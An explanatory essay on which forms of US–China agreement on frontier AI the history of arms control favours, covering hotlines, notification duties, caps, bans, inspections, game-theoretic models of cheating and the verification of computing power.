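# Which kinds of international AI agreement does the history of arms control and technology governance favor?

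## Kinds of international agreement and what counts as success

Governments have made agreements about dangerous technologies since the nineteenth century. Since 1945, most of that effort has gone into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resulting arrangements range from a hotline between two capitals to foreign inspectors stationed permanently at a missile factory. In the past few years, governments have begun to discuss similar arrangements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them). Most of that work happens in two rival countries, the United States and China. If those two, perhaps with others, made an agreement about frontier AI, which kind would past agreements suggest is most likely to succeed?

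The US and Chinese governments made a start after a summit in Washington in September 2026, announcing a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this amounts to a treaty, and the Washington summit produced no formal agreement on AI at all (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

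### The forms, by what a state has to do

States have tried at least seven things, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| What a state does | Usual form | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | A confidence-building measure: a step that lowers the risk of misreading or accident between rivals without limiting what they may possess | The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
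| Tell | A notification duty: an obligation to tell other states promptly about a defined kind of incident | The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 |
| Study together | Joint scientific work | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1988 |
| Build to a common specification | A technical standard: an agreed specification or procedure for building, testing or operating a technology | The aircraft standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, from the 1940s |
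| Withhold exports | A supplier group: an informal club of exporting countries that apply the same export rules to sensitive goods | The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, 1996 |
| Stop or limit | A prohibition, which forbids something altogether, or a cap, which sets a numerical limit | The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972; the START I treaty on nuclear arsenals, 1991 |
| Admit inspectors | An international inspection agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 |

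The order is only rough. Talks take up officials' time, while inspections expose sensitive sites to rivals. For the kinds of agreement in between, the burden depends heavily on the drafting. A duty to report every serious AI accident within a day could burden a government more than a cap set above anything it plans to build. Supplier groups are an odd case because their members mostly restrict what outsiders can buy and leave their own programs alone. They fit frontier AI badly because one of the two leading countries is the main target of the other's export controls. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

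States also combine forms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studied five international arrangements and found several that did so. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapon and has its own inspectorate. START I set caps, and the two parties inspected each other without a separate agency.

At least one Chinese expert considers a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic," according to the newsletter aisafetychina. She thinks the two sides should pick narrow areas: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, a dialogue on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. These proposals cover the first three rows of the table and a little of the fourth. She is judging what is politically possible in 2026, and whether these forms of agreement would do enough remains an open question.

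### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Governments usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, and ratification can fail. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. Leaders can make one quickly, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law.

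So far the United States and China have made only political commitments to each other on AI. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

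Speed also leads to vague wording. In one interview Bessent described the Shenzhen promise as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as covering only "major military actions", which is much narrower because most military decisions are minor. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the promise will work in practice. After the September summit each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quoted both. The White House put the next round of dialogue "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council put it "in November 2026". The texts also use different names for the technology, since the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence". Differences this small do no harm to a dialogue, but somebody would exploit them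 in a cap or a ban.

An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to how much a state gives up. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, but Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran kept complying for a time, according to IAEA reports, and then complied less and less as US sanctions grew heavier. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, by contrast, is a treaty, but it does not cover national defense.

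### Depth, breadth and verification

An agreement's depth, breadth and verification matter more than its legal label. Depth is how far the agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, so a ban on something nobody wants is shallow even if it is strictly worded. Breadth is how many states join, and which ones. Verification is how parties check that others keep the agreement.

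Negotiators rarely get wide membership, strict limits and strong inspection powers in the same agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has a very wide membership and forbids a whole class of weapons, but gives nobody the power to inspect. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for it over concerns about proprietary information. START I had deep cuts and intrusive inspection, but only two members when it was signed.

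Rules on AI have mostly been shallow, and many are also narrow. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding" and cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the rich democracies of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman does not think non-binding rules are necessarily bad. Human rights norms grew during the twentieth century partly because governments deliberately began with commitments that had broad membership and light obligations.

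Chesterman's essay also describes a more awkward precedent, the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons, in which the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even a non-binding commitment. An agreement with many signatories may therefore lack the few that matter. Frontier AI is unusual because an agreement between two governments could in principle cover most of the leading developers. But a broader agreement may be needed because AI work can move to countries outside it. Chesterman compares this problem to terrorism and cybersecurity, where bad actors relocate or hide where they are, and calls it perhaps the strongest argument for a global regime (the rules, institutions and habits through which states jointly govern an issue).

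### Four meanings of success

People who call an agreement a success may mean any of four things.

1. States concluded it. The negotiations ended in an agreed text.
2. States kept it. They did what they had promised.
3. It changed their behavior. They did something they would otherwise not have done.
4. It reduced the danger. The harm that worried people became less likely or less severe.

Whether countries join an agreement is easy to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of success. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. Compliance can be hard to establish even when a treaty provides for inspections. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but without inspections neither could confirm that the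 other was doing so.

The third needs a guess about what would have happened with no agreement, and this is where depth comes in. States mostly join agreements they already intend to keep, a distortion known as the selection effect, so a clean compliance record may reflect who signed more than what the signature did. The Lima statement is a case in point. If neither government ever meant to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, both can keep the promise forever at no cost. (It may still be useful, as a signal to the other side or as a restraint on some later government.)

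An agreement can achieve the second kind of success, compliance, without the fourth, reduced danger, which is what people care about. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, part of the package known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both sides broadly kept to the freeze. But the agreement did not count warheads, and both sides fitted their missiles with several each, so the number they could fire at each other rose. One can argue that the freeze was worth having because it made the rivalry more predictable, but the danger grew when measured by the destruction a war would have caused.

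The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two governments capped the computing power that a developer may use in a single training run. Their companies could keep to the cap and pass every inspection while finding ways to get more capable models out of less computing power.

An agreement can also fail the second test and still pass another. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which plainly fails the second test. But other members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, and it would be strange to call the whole convention a failure because one member cheated.

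### What is particular about AI

There are few leading AI developers, and most are private companies, based in two countries that distrust each other. Governments keep tight control of nuclear weapons, but the US government has much less control over the firms developing AI, as McNamara (2024) observed in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. A state that signs an agreement on frontier AI is therefore making promises about how companies will behave, and it must have the power and the will to make them comply. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members committed themselves to bring their own laws into line with human rights, Chesterman notes, but merely "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or an army, so negotiators cannot ban only the military version. AI also changes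 within months, faster than states usually negotiate. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, its drafters had to add generative AI in a hurry before the law passed in 2024. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017 and is still held up by the problem of defining them.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Much of the historical record comes from nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about whether its lessons apply to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collected substantial objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that consists largely of software. Inspectors can count and seal uranium, but not a program that can be copied in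 seconds. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private industry leads in AI. No event has given governments a shared picture of the danger of AI, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Some critics also say the comparison does harm. McNamara reports the view that talk of nuclear-scale catastrophe distracts from more realistic dangers, such as a malfunction in AI that runs national infrastructure.

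Hatz accepts most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI but still defends the comparison. She argues that most of its uses do not require a close resemblance. It provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, helps identify what will not work, and makes it possible to discuss bold proposals, since serious people in the 1940s proposed handing atomic energy to an international body. She also considers it instructive when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

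This defense is stronger for failures than for successes. Someone who wants to copy a nuclear success has to show that AI shares the conditions that made it work, and the differences between the two technologies make that hard. Some nuclear lessons concern bargaining between rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. That explanation doesn't depend on the physics of uranium, and a Chinese official could raise the same objection to an American plan for AI. Other lessons do depend on the technology. The IAEA's methods rely on material that is scarce, physical and measurable, so they carry over only as far as AI has an equivalent. Several scholars think advanced chips are one, but others doubt it, partly because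 chips give off no radiation to detect and partly because a trained model, once released, can spread without them.

Past agreements are therefore evidence about how governments behave when they bargain over something dangerous. They do not show that AI resembles a bomb, but readers who see no resemblance can still learn from them. The evidence is thin, however, because the Baruch Plan and the Cold War each happened only once, and nobody can rerun either with a different treaty.

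## The conditions under which rival states have accepted and kept limits

Rivals can limit a dangerous technology only if both want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that this willingness comes before the technical problem of checking compliance, which gets most of the attention. He argues that each government must weigh the benefits of an agreement against the concessions it requires. An agreement spares a government the burdens of competing, above all those of a war that the competition might cause. But a government that looks eager for a deal invites the other side to demand more. In early 2024, Weisiger saw little interest in arms control among the great powers because their leaders did not think the lack of an agreement was hurting them much. Even a hotline can become a source of leverage, because the more American officials stress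 its importance, the more resolve China can signal by not answering.

Rival states can have motives besides safety for accepting limits. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot by itself explain the Cold War negotiations. He says the United States and the Soviet Union also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared such challenges could lead to a war between them. A US–China agreement on frontier AI could appeal to both countries for a similar reason, and other countries would have reason to resent it.

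### Military value, horribleness and feasibility

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, surveys past attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to the New START treaty. They begin with states' desire for control, which they treat as a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it wounds soldiers cruelly, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes a crisis more dangerous, or upsets the social order. Medieval popes, for example, banned the crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight.

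They then ask whether control is feasible, which depends on four things:

- whether states can agree on a clear line between what they permit and what they forbid
- whether states are able to comply, given imperfect control over their own forces
- whether each can tell if the others are complying
- how many states have to take part.

A weapon's military value has mattered most to whether states accept and keep limits on it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet the nuclear powers have kept them, while most states have given up gas. Many of the successful limits therefore cover weapons that armies can do without. Gas has some military use, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth think most states abstain because that advantage is modest and the enemy would retaliate with gas.

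Complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940, and the restraint collapsed within weeks. Complicated rules did work for years in the US–Soviet nuclear treaties, but those treaties had only two parties and applied to what each side built in peacetime.

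Legal status made little difference. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an updated version of the survey, that fear of retaliation mattered a great deal. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

New technologies are also hard to limit because negotiators have to guess how they will develop. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas in projectiles, but in 1915 Germany released it from canisters instead. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by forbidding any laser weapon designed to blind, whatever its power or construction.

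Horribleness is the weak part of this account because it is hard to measure separately from the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, yet the laser ban has held. Once we know that states banned a weapon, we can conclude that they found it horrible enough. The feasibility criteria are more useful for prediction because, before anybody signs, one can count the necessary parties and ask whether a violation would be visible.

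### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a party would gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, nobody gains by breaking a rule that the others have settled on. Two navies that choose a common radio channel for distress calls have no reason to switch secretly, since the one that switched would stop hearing the other. They may disagree over which channel to choose, but they don't need inspectors once they have chosen.

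In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had complied. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis applied this logic in 1978 to arms. Each state has a reason to arm regardless of what others do, all would gain from mutual restraint, and no authority above them can enforce a bargain.

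An agreement on AI could address either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats standard-setting as the first and capability races as the second. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the race by assuming that each of two rival governments cares more about its lead over the other than about absolute safety. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone to make its systems safer loses ground, so both cut safety work to the minimum.

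*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption. If racing is dangerous even for the winner, a country does best when neither side races. The paper's example gives each country 5 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets an intermediate payoff. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither side wants to cheat on a partner who complies, but each needs assurance that the partner will comply.

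The two papers differ mainly over how dangerous governments believe the race to be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop safely can expect a total of 59 points each. If both develop unsafely, each can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance that they avoid losing everything. When the risk of ruin is below about 13 percent, both do better if both race, so an agreement to develop safely would not benefit them. Above that, both would gain from mutual restraint, although the unsafe choice stays tempting in every round. The 13 percent figure follows from the payoffs of this one game and does not estimate the real danger. But two governments that privately think the risk is small may have no use for a limit, however well designed.

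A country that is ahead in a race has less reason to sign a treaty, since it gives up a likely win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the race could still gain from a treaty, given plausible values for the prize and the chance of catastrophe. If the leading country is still unwilling, the country behind can offer concessions.

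### When cheating pays: an illustration

In a prisoner's dilemma a state will keep an agreement if cheating does not pay. Put roughly, it complies when

**probability of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating**

Suppose countries have a duty to notify each other of AI accidents. With illustrative numbers in arbitrary units, a government would gain 1 by hiding an accident, but the others would find out with probability 0.3, and it would then lose 5 in trust and cooperation. Its expected loss from hiding the accident is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1, so it reports the accident.

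Secretly exceeding a cap on the computing power used to train AI models might bring a decisive lead, so suppose the gain is 20. Suppose also that the loss if caught is 30, since the other side would respond much more harshly, and that the probability of detection is still 0.3. The expected loss is only 9, so the government cheats. The cap holds only when the probability of detection reaches 20/30, or about 0.67.

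Negotiators could also keep detection as it is and raise the loss to about 67, or loosen the cap until exceeding it would bring a gain of no more than 9. Raising the loss is difficult because somebody has to be willing to impose it. Proposals for AI agreements have neglected this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not specify what should happen after a violation is detected. If a violation has no consequences, the loss is zero, and even perfect detection will not deter anyone.

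Inspections that improve detection would also expose secrets unrelated to the cap. Suppose the cap is worth 10 to each government, and inspections would raise the probability of detection to 0.7, which is enough. A government that values its secrets at 4 still gains 6, so it signs. If it values them at 12, it refuses even if it intended to comply, and outsiders can't distinguish its refusal from that of a government that planned to cheat.

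### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a theory of arms control on this problem. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the settlement that their arms would have won them. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it, which leaves unexplained why states so often refuse.

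Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches. Each round goes as follows.

1. The watching state either offers terms on whatever the two are disputing or acts against its rival, by war, sanctions or arming itself.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and whether to accept the terms.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
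4. Successful arming becomes visible at once. Otherwise the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if its rival is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, the first state arms and the second may respond. In a deal it refrains, and the watching state rewards it with better terms, which it withdraws if it catches any cheating. Such a deal can work without inspections, with only spies and satellites to check it, if

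*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

On the left, *S* is everything the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds or because the rival detects it first. The right side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the cheating state could extract once armed and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed, so it can expect to gain *W* − *V* times the chance of success, minus the cost. *δ* discounts the future. This is the same inequality as in the illustration, with the lost reward as the loss if caught.

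If *τ* is too low, inspections can raise it. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however great the temptation. But inspectors also learn where a rival is weak. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or arming, than keep the deal. When deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would have been better off with one.

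The size of the gap depends on what the agreement limits and on its terms. Inspection must be more intrusive when the items are small and a state can make them quickly, in many places, and in plants that look civilian. It is also more dangerous when the items are near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on zero would shift the balance of power more. By the same reasoning, a cap can be easier to monitor than a ban on the same thing.

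One of the three arms rivalries used to test the theory was between the United States and Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Spying could not supply that proof. Iraq had kept much of its biological program hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could have supplied it, but the sites they most needed to see were also vital to Saddam's safety. The security office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded him, his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while Washington was backing plots against him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials worried about what inspectors would learn. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. American officials took Iraq's obstruction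 of inspections as proof of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but never armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open yards. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspections, because conscription gave a country a hidden reserve of trained men and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France would then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

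An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which by then could count missile silos without the other side's permission. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could not rely on satellites, because mobile launchers moved around at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept such inspections on their own territory either. The talks succeeded after US negotiators reduced the demand to inspections at a single production site, using a sensor that recognized banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets.

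The Iraqi case is the most persuasive, because a government with no active weapons program still obstructed the inspectors who could have cleared it. A study that Coe and Vaynman draw on found no evidence for the rival explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was armed. They also note that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arms races the trade-off caused. And because they picked the cases for variety, we can't tell from them how often the problem is decisive.

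### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They observe that nearly all weapons have related civilian technologies, so calling a technology "dual use" explains little. They look at two variables instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on their physical features, whether they follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them and how fast one can become the other. When the uses look alike, a rival needs more intrusive monitoring to spot a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which tends to spread as it gets cheaper. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one use learns about many others.

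Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both variables. Some changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology. States limited both. | 16 cases, among them warships, aircraft and artillery. Many limits, which states checked by intelligence or by restricted inspections. |
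| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases. Limits on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, some with intrusive inspections. None on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without effective verification. |

Space technology offers the best evidence, because its military and civilian uses became harder to separate while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, with no inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The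 superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

Worsening US–Soviet relations during those years could also explain some of the failure. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that talks on anti-satellite weapons had already stalled in 1979, the year the two governments signed a treaty on missiles.

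The two papers disagree about missiles, although Vaynman is an author of both. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change between 1964 and 1972 more to changes in the rockets than to better satellites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. A few years later its missiles were going into silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The cause matters for AI because a sharper view of a data center would not show whether it was training a medical model or a military one.

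The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and the claim that narrow, distinguishable technologies offer the best prospects rests on only two cases. Verified agreements are also scarce outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since 1945 but only two major ones on other weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a narrow range of uses, which helps explain why states have let inspectors into their power plants.

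### How AI stands on each condition

*Wanting a limit.* Many armed forces believe AI can give them a decisive advantage. Lamberth and Scharre expect this belief to make governments reluctant to give anything up, even where it is exaggerated. A strong belief that frontier AI is dangerous would make governments more willing to accept limits.

Rival states have found it easier to accept and keep limits that are clearly defined. "No AI" is much vaguer than "no gas" because nobody can say exactly where AI begins. Rules on particular uses of AI, or on quantities of computing power, can be more precise.

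*Ability to comply.* Governments would have to control private companies as well as their own forces.

*Number of parties.* Few countries can train the most capable models, since training needs large numbers of advanced chips and only a few suppliers control key steps in making them. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more countries and groups matter to an agreement once copies spread.

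Vaynman and Volpe class AI among the technologies that are highly integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they expect controls on military AI to fail for that reason. They suggest that governments restrict what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their 24 cases exclude components and enabling technologies, on the ground that these are not weapons in themselves, so their forecast for AI extrapolates from other technologies. The forecast also covers only limits on military uses. A cap on all large training runs would not require anyone to tell civilian runs from military ones, but it would sacrifice civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman note a parallel from the 1920s, when the great powers could have made land forces easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles,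 but at enormous economic cost.

*Detection.* Large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that they become detectable at roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. That estimate rests on one analysis, and the paper acknowledges that it did not look closely at deliberate concealment or at how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Finding forbidden research is a different task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, some for uncovering secret projects. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could also change its software after inspectors left, much faster than it could build a missile.

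*Protecting secrets.* Researchers are looking for an AI equivalent of the missile sensor of 1987. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to monitor the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. If such methods worked between rivals, they would ease the trade-off by making violations easier to detect without revealing what a model contains.

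### What each form of agreement needs

Some forms of agreement need more of these conditions than others. The ratings below describe typical cases, and unusual drafting can change any of them.

| Form | Gain from cheating | Detection needed | Secrets at risk | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | Low | Little: silence on a hotline is obvious | Few | Both sides fear an accidental clash |
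| Notification duty | Low to moderate | Some chance that others find out anyway | Some, in the report itself | A clear definition of an incident |
| Joint scientific work | Low, apart from holding back results | Little | Depends on the subject | Topics that help neither side gain a lead |
| Technical standard | Low for compatibility, higher if safety is costly | Little for compatibility, testing for safety | Few, unless tests open up the product | Agreement on one standard |
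| Supplier group | Moderate: lost sales | Trade records and intelligence | Few | All major suppliers take part |
| Cap | High | High, though small violations may be tolerable | Many, if counting needs inspectors | Something countable that tracks the danger |
| Prohibition | High if the technology is useful | Very high if one violation could be decisive | Many, if civilian uses look the same | A clear line, and low military value or a strong fear of retaliation |
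| International inspection agency | Depends on the limit it checks | The agency supplies it | Many, unless the agency can keep them | Both sides trust the agency, and someone acts on its findings |

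## The argument for modest agreements and the doubt about their compliance record

The ratings above support an argument for starting small. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agreement between rivals lasts when a party gains little by cheating, or when the others can easily see that it has cheated.
2. A party that cheats on a limit to frontier AI could gain a lot, and the others would find the cheating hard to see.
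3. Modest agreements, such as a hotline or a dialogue, leave little to gain by cheating and need little observation.
4. Modest agreements on frontier AI therefore have better odds than ambitious ones.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an ambitious agreement. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of the model, their information security and their governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

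### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 leaves out the loss a cheater suffers once caught. Spies could count the warships that the Washington Naval Treaty limited but could not weigh them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

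However, a mild response can be enough to end a violation. The 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, required each country to place its early-warning radars near its border. The Soviet Union built one about 700 kilometers inside its border, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. As Chayes and Chayes (1993) recount in *On Compliance*, the United States complained for years and tied the dispute to progress on future agreements, but never seriously pursued withdrawal. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

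Premise 2 applies more to improvements in training methods than to large data centers, which are hard to hide. People can also change how observable AI is. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* recommends developing and testing ways to monitor the use of computing power, mainly because these would make agreements easier to reach. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more pessimistic and thinks what it would take to make AI rules verifiable is politically "untenable" for both great powers at present. That judgment depends on current politics, which a serious accident could change.

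Premise 3 holds for a hotline but less well for a duty to report accidents. An agreement that seems modest can still require a government to reveal something it badly wants to hide. If a leading Chinese developer lost control of a model, a report to Washington might reveal how advanced the model was and where its safeguards had failed. Negotiators could define "accident" so narrowly that no report would embarrass anyone. Governments would then comply easily but learn almost nothing from the agreement.

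The conclusion covers only whether governments sign modest agreements and keep them, not whether those agreements reduce the danger. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The objection that most agreements ask for little

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violators, and some concluded that punishment is largely unnecessary. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion, using a story about school orchestras to explain why.

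A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have damaged music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the music was.

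A treaty is shallow if it requires states to do roughly what they already planned to do. States have little reason to break such a treaty, so nobody needs to punish them. Downs and colleagues argue that shallow treaties account for most of the good compliance record, and that deeper agreements, which require real sacrifice, will need serious enforcement.

They support the second claim with a model of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement. Cutting tariffs is a prisoner's dilemma for them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even permanent punishment, with future gains discounted at 5 percent per period, sustains a cut of only about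 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the example, but the finding that deeper agreements need heavier punishment is more general.

Cold War arms control offers some support. SALT I left both sides free to add warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, required each side to give up some launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between those limits and what both sides already planned to build.

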